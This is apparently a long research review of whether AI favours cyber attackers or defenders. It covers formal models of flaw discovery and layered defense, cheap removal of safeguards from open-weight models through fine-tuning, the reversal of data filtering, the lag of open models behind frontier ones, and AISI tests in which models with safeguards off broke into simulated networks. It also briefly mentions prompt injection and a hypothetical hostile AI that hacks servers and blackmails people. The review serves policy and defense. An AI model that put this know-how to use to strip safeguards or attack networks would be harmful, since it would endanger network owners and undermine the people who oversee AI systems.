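The formula makes four assumptions that are not quite true: the two sides' discoveries are independent, nobody adds new flaws, discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left, and a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it.

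If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If they find the same flaws in the same order, equal efforts leave the attacker with no zero-days, although an attacker with an effort of 8 against a defender's 2 would still get six. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that the discoveries of highly optimised tools might overlap more than those of human searchers. For human searchers, they cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 claim that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defensive searching barely hinders attackers. The formula supports this claim when flaws are plentiful. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker keeps 9.9 zero-days on average.

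New flaws are a bigger problem, because programmers add them whenever they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out a similar condition for attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that trick an AI assistant into leaking private data. They assume a fixed number N of possible attacks, and at least a chance ε that the defender notices any given attack that still works in each round of testing. If the defender repairs whatever it notices and no later update undoes a repair, the chance that at least one attack still works after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance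 per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none is left. For a million attacks, 369 rounds are enough.

The guarantee is weaker if the list of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does, for instance, when an AI model becomes able to read longer texts and so can be given longer attacks. The defender will eventually stop any particular attack, but there may always be another one that still works. It helps if one repair stops a family of related attacks. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each round tests one of them at random. Repairing them one by one takes about 519 rounds on average, but if they fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a family, it takes about 29.

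Diminishing returns delay saturation but do not change the pattern. Suppose each unit of effort finds one of ten flaws at random, including flaws the searcher already knows. If the attacker and defender each put in 10 units, the attacker is left with about 2.3 zero-days on average, rather than none. If each puts in 30, the attacker is still left with about 0.4. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the pattern held under diminishing returns.

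The result assumes that defenders fix what they find, and it can fail if they don't. If they fix only a fraction f of those flaws, f × min(N, D) replaces min(N, D) in the formula for the number of flaws an attacker can still use. If there are ten flaws and both sides find them all, the attacker can use three when defenders fix 70% and five when they fix half. With only half fixed, the attacker's total keeps rising as both sides improve, and the phase that favours defenders never comes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have few security staff. Better discovery may just give them a longer list of known holes, so the speed of repair in real networks matters at least as much as the speed of discovery.

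Fast repair is also useful after a break-in, because it shortens the time in which the attacker can profit. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to try. The attacker gives up if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws before a break-in and μ is the rate at which it repairs the damage afterwards. On the attacker's side, v is the gain per day of access, r is how fast a unit of effort finds flaws, and c is what that unit costs. If AI made attackers' searching ten times as productive for the same money, the defender could restore deterrence by making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast. If the left side is only a quarter of the right side, the attacker breaks in half the time.

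This result is encouraging for defense against criminals who want money, but much less so for defense against fanatics. An attacker who places an enormous value on the damage has a very large v, and the defender may not be able to afford the investment needed to deter them. Majumdar and Chavan find that even against ordinary criminals, a defender sometimes does better to accept some break-ins than to pay for full deterrence.

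Saturation may be impossible in some kinds of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is missile defense, where they expect growth on both sides to keep helping the attacker. If an attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the ship fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where P is the chance that an interceptor stops its target and Q is the chance that a missile which gets through hits the ship. If P is 80% and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. To stop every missile, the ship would have to fill the air with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it because they can hover and coordinate, although Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain. They left attacks with pathogens, another possible exception, for later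 work.

### Layers, speed and attackers who learn

An attacker with a good zero-day may still have to get past passwords, restricted permissions and software that detects unusual behaviour to steal a company's secrets. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asks what happens to these layers of defense if AI allows huge numbers of attacks. Ordinary automated attacks are copies of one another, so a defense that stops one usually stops them all. Lohn assumes that AI agents are creative enough to make each attempt truly different.

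Suppose a defense has n layers, each fails with probability p, and attackers make k independent attempts. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − p^n)^k. With ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. If attackers make five million attempts, 27 layers are enough to keep the risk below 0.1%, so a millionfold increase in attempts requires less than three times as many layers. Lohn acknowledges that each layer may slow people down or add expense, so 17 more could still be a considerable burden.

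Layers can also work by delaying attackers until somebody notices them. In Lohn's model, λ is the rate at which defenders detect an attacker at each layer, and τ is the time the attacker needs to get past it. The speed ratio, λτ, is the average number of detections in the time it takes to break one layer, so a value above 1 means defenders are fast compared with attackers. The chance that a single attack gets through n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where e is about 2.718.

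The ratio matters so much because it is in the exponent, where the number of layers multiplies it. A slight slowdown in detection gives the attacker a better chance at every layer, and these advantages compound. With ten layers, the results are:

| Speed ratio | Chance that one attack gets through | Chance that at least one of 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 485 million | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.4% |
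| 0.8 | 1 in 3,000 | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 148 | 99.9% |

If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the ratio between their speeds stays the same. Attackers can make ten times as many attempts in a year, but at a ratio of 1 the defender can make up for that with two or three more layers of defense. If only the attackers become faster, the defender is in serious trouble.

Lohn doesn't predict which way the ratio will move. Much of an attack is already automatic, and some steps are hard to speed up, such as waiting for an employee to click on a link. Defenders can slow an attack by limiting file transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

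In Lohn's last model, once an attacker has worked out how to break a layer, it stays broken for that attacker until somebody notices the intrusion. He imagines 100,000 separate attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that anyone gets through all 15 layers is less than 5%. Doubling the number of attackers raises it to about 9%, but doubling the number of layers cuts it to about two in 100 million.

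These results depend on the layers failing independently, and real layers often share a weakness. A stolen administrator password may open several at once. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a shortcut past every layer, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding it, however many layers there are. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and that a defender who catches an attacker can use records to identify and repair every layer that attacker broke. But he doesn't count the benefit to defenders when a repair prompted by one attacker also blocks others using the same flaw.

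Attackers may also aim their AI at the defenses they meet. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this as a loss of defensive effectiveness that grows with the defender's investment, because there is more deployed defense to undermine. Bono compares the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI with that of one more unit of the defender's, so a ratio below 1 favors the defender. Most organizations have many places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 with one such place, and the defender has a fixed capacity for handling warnings. With ten places and no sharing of information between them, the ratio rises to 5. If everything the defender learns in one place helps equally in all the others, the ratio returns to 0.5. With half as much sharing, it is 0.91.

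Bono argues, outside the formal model, that organisations will share too little with each other, since each bears the full burden of sharing but gets only part of the benefit. If so, AI-assisted defense may fall short for reasons that have little to do with technology. Either way, a state that badly wants to break into a particular target probably won't give up, and Bono expects it to switch to simpler attacks that leave fewer traces.

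### Why Lohn's survey has no single answer

Each model isolates a few factors, but a real contest involves dozens. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict from work by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, and considered how AI might affect each one. He lists 44 expected effects, some good for attackers and some for defenders.

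Many of the original arguments are plausible, whether they favour attackers or defenders. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Attackers choose the target and the moment and need only one success, but they also have to penetrate every layer. AI doesn't shift all of these factors in favour of the same side. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, says in its summary of the survey that AI will make computer systems larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, but may also reduce the number of network connections they have to monitor. It adds that AI could replace known human weaknesses, but that AI components are often vulnerable themselves.

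People also use "the balance" to mean different things, such as what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far a small country can threaten a large one, or how much inconvenience everyone puts up with to stay safe. The balance may differ for each of these, and for a bank and a village school. Even the costs are uncertain, and Lohn mentions earlier work in which estimates for offensive operations varied by a factor of a million. He concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor useful, and that it makes more sense to ask which technologies and policies would help defenders.

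Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that harmful uses of AI are often easier to develop, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But they also say that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more, because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. That judgement was about AI in April 2026. AI's hacking ability has improved quickly since then, although breaking into a network isn't the same skill as deceiving the people who run it.

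CSET says that for defenders to gain more than attackers, AI would have to reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then make full use of their ability to delay attackers. These conditions are close to the ones that matter in the models, namely fixing the flaws you find and detecting intruders quickly.

### Aligned AI against hostile AI

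Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity could survive even a hostile actor with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. His example is Kim Jong Un, who has nuclear weapons. With North Korea's present technology, Kim would probably have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today he leads a poor and isolated country because others are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

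Barak suggests thinking of intelligence as computing power, which people can devote to attack, defense or ordinary business. Societies are fairly safe now because they spend much more on police, armies and other protection than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks. If AI multiplies what both sides can do, defenders should stay ahead as long as aligned systems have more computing power than hostile ones. He also thinks that attacks get disproportionately harder as they get larger, since killing 1,000 people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis because he expects aligned systems to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare.

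However, Garfinkel and Dafoe's work suggests that a constant ratio of resources doesn't guarantee a constant level of safety. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender always makes twice the attacker's effort, efforts of 1 and 2 give the attacker 0.8 zero-days, efforts of 2.5 and 5 give 1.25, and efforts of 5 and 10 give none. In missile defense, the number of hits keeps rising as both sides' resources grow. Barak partly allows for this by saying that the "safe ratios" could change. But nobody knows what the ratios are, so having more computing power than the attackers may not be enough.

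Another objection is that defensive AI has to obey the law. A hostile AI can run copies of itself on hacked servers, steal money, and blackmail or hire people to do its work. A company's defensive AI can't shut down a dangerous system on someone else's computer without the owner's permission. Perhaps a police AI could, but only if the system was already breaking the law, and a careful attacker might do nothing illegal until it was too late to stop it. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but a powerful AI with permission to break into computers would be dangerous too. Lawful defenders do have some advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. It isn't clear which side gains more.

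The most serious objection is that defenders may have to succeed in every domain. If a hostile AI could take over by defeating them in just one, such as hacking, biology or the manipulation of people, strong defenses in the others wouldn't stop it. With Lohn's layers, an attacker has to get through all of them, so if five independent layers each stop 95% of attacks, only about one attack in 3.2 million succeeds. But if there are five separate domains and defenders have a 95% chance of holding each one, they have only a 77% chance of holding all five.

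So the disagreement is largely about whether an attacker could win decisively in any single domain. Barak expects it to remain extremely hard to wipe out humanity completely, however much effort an attacker makes. His critics could be right even if attackers have no general advantage, as long as there is one field where a single successful attack would be decisive and defenders couldn't reliably prevent it. They often suggest biology, where one engineered disease might be enough.

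## Models anyone can download: whether safeguards hold and how long a lead lasts

Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on how good the attackers' AI is. Most hostile actors will use a model that someone else built, and the best models they can run unmonitored are open-weight models, which anyone can download. So it matters whether these models' safeguards can withstand attempts to remove them, and how long open-weight models take to match the newest abilities of frontier models.

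### What the holder of the weights can undo

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals with a modest amount of further training. They can also choose not to run the filters that scan requests and answers, because those are separate programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so researchers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

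Developers also can't take back a model that anyone can download. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Before that release, OpenAI's researchers tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone modified it to do harm. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of what it can do once someone has altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't train such a model from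 scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a "High" model gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The altered model was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests some other open model already scored about as well as the unaltered version OpenAI planned to release.

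The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and without hints no model got through any of the simulated networks. Most failures had little to do with security, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising ideas too soon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal safety group agreed that the altered model was below "High", and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

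OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and its researchers admit that larger training sets and better software tools might have improved the model's performance. They also didn't train the rival open models for malicious use, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. The comparison therefore probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals, which if anything supports the decision to release it.

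They point out a weakness in their own reasoning about comparison. If a new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, its developer can call the added risk small, and so can the next developer. If each release is 5% more capable than the one before, open models are 80% more capable after a dozen releases, although no single release looked important.

In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop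 it from attempting the attack. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that Moonshot has since published the weights.

So within a year, open models went from failing every simulated network in OpenAI's study to sometimes completing a different one, The Last Ones. That network is easier than a real target because it has a deliberate way in and nobody defending it. K3 was also well behind the best American models, which reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, those models produced about 20 exploits of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any program on the target, while K3 produced none.

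### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more promising because it leaves less for an attacker to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the documents for related terms and, in one version, had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore it, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Attackers had typically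 undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

However, a model that never learned a fact can still use it if it's supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A second method, "circuit breaking", scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, and it prevented this. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They also tried training a model on false information about the subject, which often improved its scores. All these tests used multiple-choice questions about biology, which a model can answer without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

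Later researchers have filtered more precisely, usually with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

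An attacker can take the finished model and teach it what is missing without repeating the original training, so the 7,000 figure doesn't measure the attacker's extra work. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times as robust to this kind of reteaching as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by both filtering out medical text and pushing the model away from it at regular intervals throughout training. Their billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. With their smallest model, the improvement was only threefold. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the larger model was trained on, and Glarou and Jaggi managed to undo every method they tested.

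Undoing data filtering costs little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. Restoring the largest model's lost abilities took at most about $80 of computing time. The researchers estimate that someone could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100.

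The attacker OpenAI imagined had millions to spend and could easily afford that. But the estimate covers only computing. It assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may have neither. Wallace and colleagues thought a novice probably lacked the expertise to assemble the biology data used in their study. So the novices who would gain most from a model's help would also find it hardest to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. Filtering may hold some of them back, even if it barely slows a state.

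Partial filtering seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model's biology scores were about what one would expect without the reduction. Filtering may not suit hacking at all, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, and a model that has never read about security holes won't be much good at fixing them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

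Defenses are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. Other researchers are trying to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one removable part of the model, so that the developer could publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for trusted users.

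The futility argument is right that none of these safeguards constrains a determined, well-funded person who has the weights. Any protection has to be added before release, so it requires the developer's cooperation but not the eventual user's.

### Measuring the lead

If safeguards on open models can't hold for long, it matters a good deal how far those models lag behind closed ones. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

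The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from some a data analyst could do to others that require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model gets five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The other kind is a long attack on a simulated network, such as The Last Ones. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives the upper figure of nearly seven months.

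Several things could bias the result. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, and the network results come from a few simulations without active defenders. When a model stalled halfway through a network, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The lag is also counted from release dates, which leaves out the time a laboratory has a model before releasing it, so the lag behind laboratories' unreleased models is longer.

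Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects this of Kimi K3, which seemed brittle to him despite its high scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, so he is not a neutral judge. The choice of test matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring several years of progress with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. For example, once open and closed models can both do nearly everything in an old test, the gap between them disappears from the scores.

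Newer estimates are broadly similar. Barry's hacking estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking tasks that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 did the same a few months later.

The lag looks shorter for AI in general. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

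| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) or 6 months (Ergo) |

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

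### Why the leaders stay ahead while everyone else catches up

Abilities would spread even if nobody published any weights, because the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing. The function f_h gives the number of calculations that money buys, which rises as chips become better value. The function f_a gives the performance, p, that those calculations produce, which rises as algorithms improve.

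These improvements have two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spenders as well.

By some estimates, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and better algorithms halve the calculations needed for image recognition every nine months. Suppose both rates applied to a model that costs $100 million to train. Two years later, a follower could match it for about $8 million. But a leader who spent another $100 million could train a model that would have cost nearly $1.3 billion two years before, and so would still be ahead.

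Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers who spend the most will usually be the first to build models with dangerous abilities, and that everyone else will get them later. This lead doesn't protect anyone by itself, since a hospital with old software is just as vulnerable to a hacking model whether or not a better model exists. It helps only if people use the better model for defence, such as by finding and fixing flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field, and think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers.

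Their calculation applies to developers who train their own models. When a model's weights are published, others can use it without paying to train one, which is one reason the measured lags are months and not years. Published weights also limit the effect of restrictions on chip sales, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one.

### What has to happen before the lead runs out

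The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". During that time, somebody has to notice what the new model can do and tell the people at risk. Defenders need access to the model, or one like it, to search their own software for flaws. They then have to write patches and get users to install them.

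If these steps happen one after another, together they have to take less time than the lag. Suppose it takes a month to arrange access, two months to find the important flaws, one to write the patches and three to get them installed. That adds up to seven months, which is all of AISI's upper estimate for the lag, and better flaw-finding can't shorten the nearly half of it spent on installation. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments learn about dangerous abilities directly from the leading developers, which would at least save time at the start.

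Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how short a lead can be. Anthropic's model appeared in April 2026, and AISI counts it among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. If open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability can be expected between August and November 2026. With the older lag of six to ten months, it would be expected between October 2026 and February 2027.

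AISI warned that its measurements can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat a jump like that one, and the evidence since then is mixed. In July, three months after Mythos Preview appeared, K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. GLM-5.3 was available by August, and if it was six to seven months behind, it matched closed models from early in the year, before Mythos Preview. So the earliest date in the forecast was probably too early.

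By December, however, the August-to-November window had passed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the frontier in general ability. If its hacking ability has kept pace, people can already download a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April. Defenders would be unwise to assume otherwise. Each jump at the frontier also starts a new buffer, whether or not defenders have finished dealing with the previous jump.

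### Copying from the leaders

Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's research for the cost of the queries and the training. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder, a news site about AI, suggests that K3's weak hacking results support the accusation.

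The connection is plausible because a student model learns only from the answers it receives. If the teacher's safeguards block questions about hacking, the student may gain a lot of general ability but less hacking ability. But the results don't prove this, since Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking ability, or K3 may have the general weakness that Clark suspects.

If the explanation is right, it counts against the claim that safety research works only on developers who apply it. A refusal that Anthropic trained into its own model would have made a competitor's model less dangerous without the competitor's cooperation. The developer of a closed model can also look for and close accounts that send suspiciously many questions. These measures can't remove an ability that others develop for themselves, but they might lengthen the lag.

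### Does open release help attackers or defenders?

Open release helps both malicious and legitimate users, and people disagree about who gains more. Mozilla's case for openness includes speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone app that works offline and diagnoses diseased cassava plants for East African farmers. Casper and colleagues add that publishing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a nearly frontier-level system. Open models also suit defenders who have little money or can't send their code to another company. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

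Attackers get the same low price and the same privacy. Clark expects open models to bring many benefits, including a boom in new businesses, but he points out that most AI safety policy assumes a few companies can control how people use their models. An open model as strong as K3 removes that control. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images.

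Much of the disagreement is about which models attackers and defenders could use if a given model weren't openly released. An open model adds little for defenders who can already use the best closed models, but it may add a lot for an attacker whom a closed developer would ban. If only a few large companies can use the closed models, an open release may be the first real help that everyone else gets. Open models' lack of safeguards also matters less if the safeguards on closed models work poorly. Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways around even the filters on commercial services, and criminals buy resold access.

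Delaying the release of a model's weights is a possible compromise. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for trouble while it can still change its plans. A developer could also let defenders spend a few months using the new model to look for flaws in their software before it publishes the weights. That would lengthen the adaptation buffer without giving up openness, but the developer would lose some of its advantage over competitors, and careless developers won't do this voluntarily.

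Governments could require such a delay, at least from companies they can regulate. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing in China, and their models have led other downloadable models in hacking ability.

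## Controlled tests of AI attack and defense in software

In the formal models, the outcome depends on how quickly attackers find usable flaws, how quickly defenders find the same flaws, and how many the defenders fix. Researchers have measured each factor under controlled conditions, but never all three in one test. In some experiments, an AI model attacked a simulated company network or a real web browser. In others, AI systems searched programs for flaws and wrote fixes.

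### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks "cyber ranges". The model gets a goal, such as taking control of certain machines, and has to plan and carry out the whole attack by itself.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a small company network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that it finished three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model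 had solved.

AISI's next big test, Zero Energy, had no planted route, unlike The Last Ones. It represents the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI, and that the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most powerful accounts, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software blocks suspicious programs.

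AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. Each model started with no passwords, on a computer connected to the network, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The perfect record is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in 12 straight runs only about 3% of the time.

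Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how the two Astra models got into the network. They treated it as an open research problem, formed hypotheses, tested them, and built their own tools when existing ones didn't work. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its ranges before. It suggests that fixing every known vulnerability may not be enough to keep a network safe.

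But several things made the attack easier than it should have been. Most importantly, a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems they were supposed to break into first. AISI says they effectively started with a foothold. The test therefore shows that the models can move through a well-secured network, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

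AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI told journalists that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky hacking requests and extra checks on anyone who wants fuller access. To run the $168 attack that AISI measured, a criminal would have to defeat the safeguards, steal the weights, or wait until an open-weight model can do the same thing.

Zorz lists further limits. One of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to its warnings. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, old forgotten software or employees. Thesis9 points out that a real network would give an attacker more ways in but also more to navigate.

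AISI may have underestimated the models in other ways. The models had no human help or internet access, and better supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved their results. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

Tests on real products have had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human judgements of difficulty seem to be a poor guide to which targets are safe from AI.

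### From a public fix to a working attack

An attacker can learn of a flaw from its published fix and exploit it during the patch gap described earlier. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they release the version that contains it, which makes the gap longer. The problem is old, but exploiting the gap took so much time and skill that few attackers tried.

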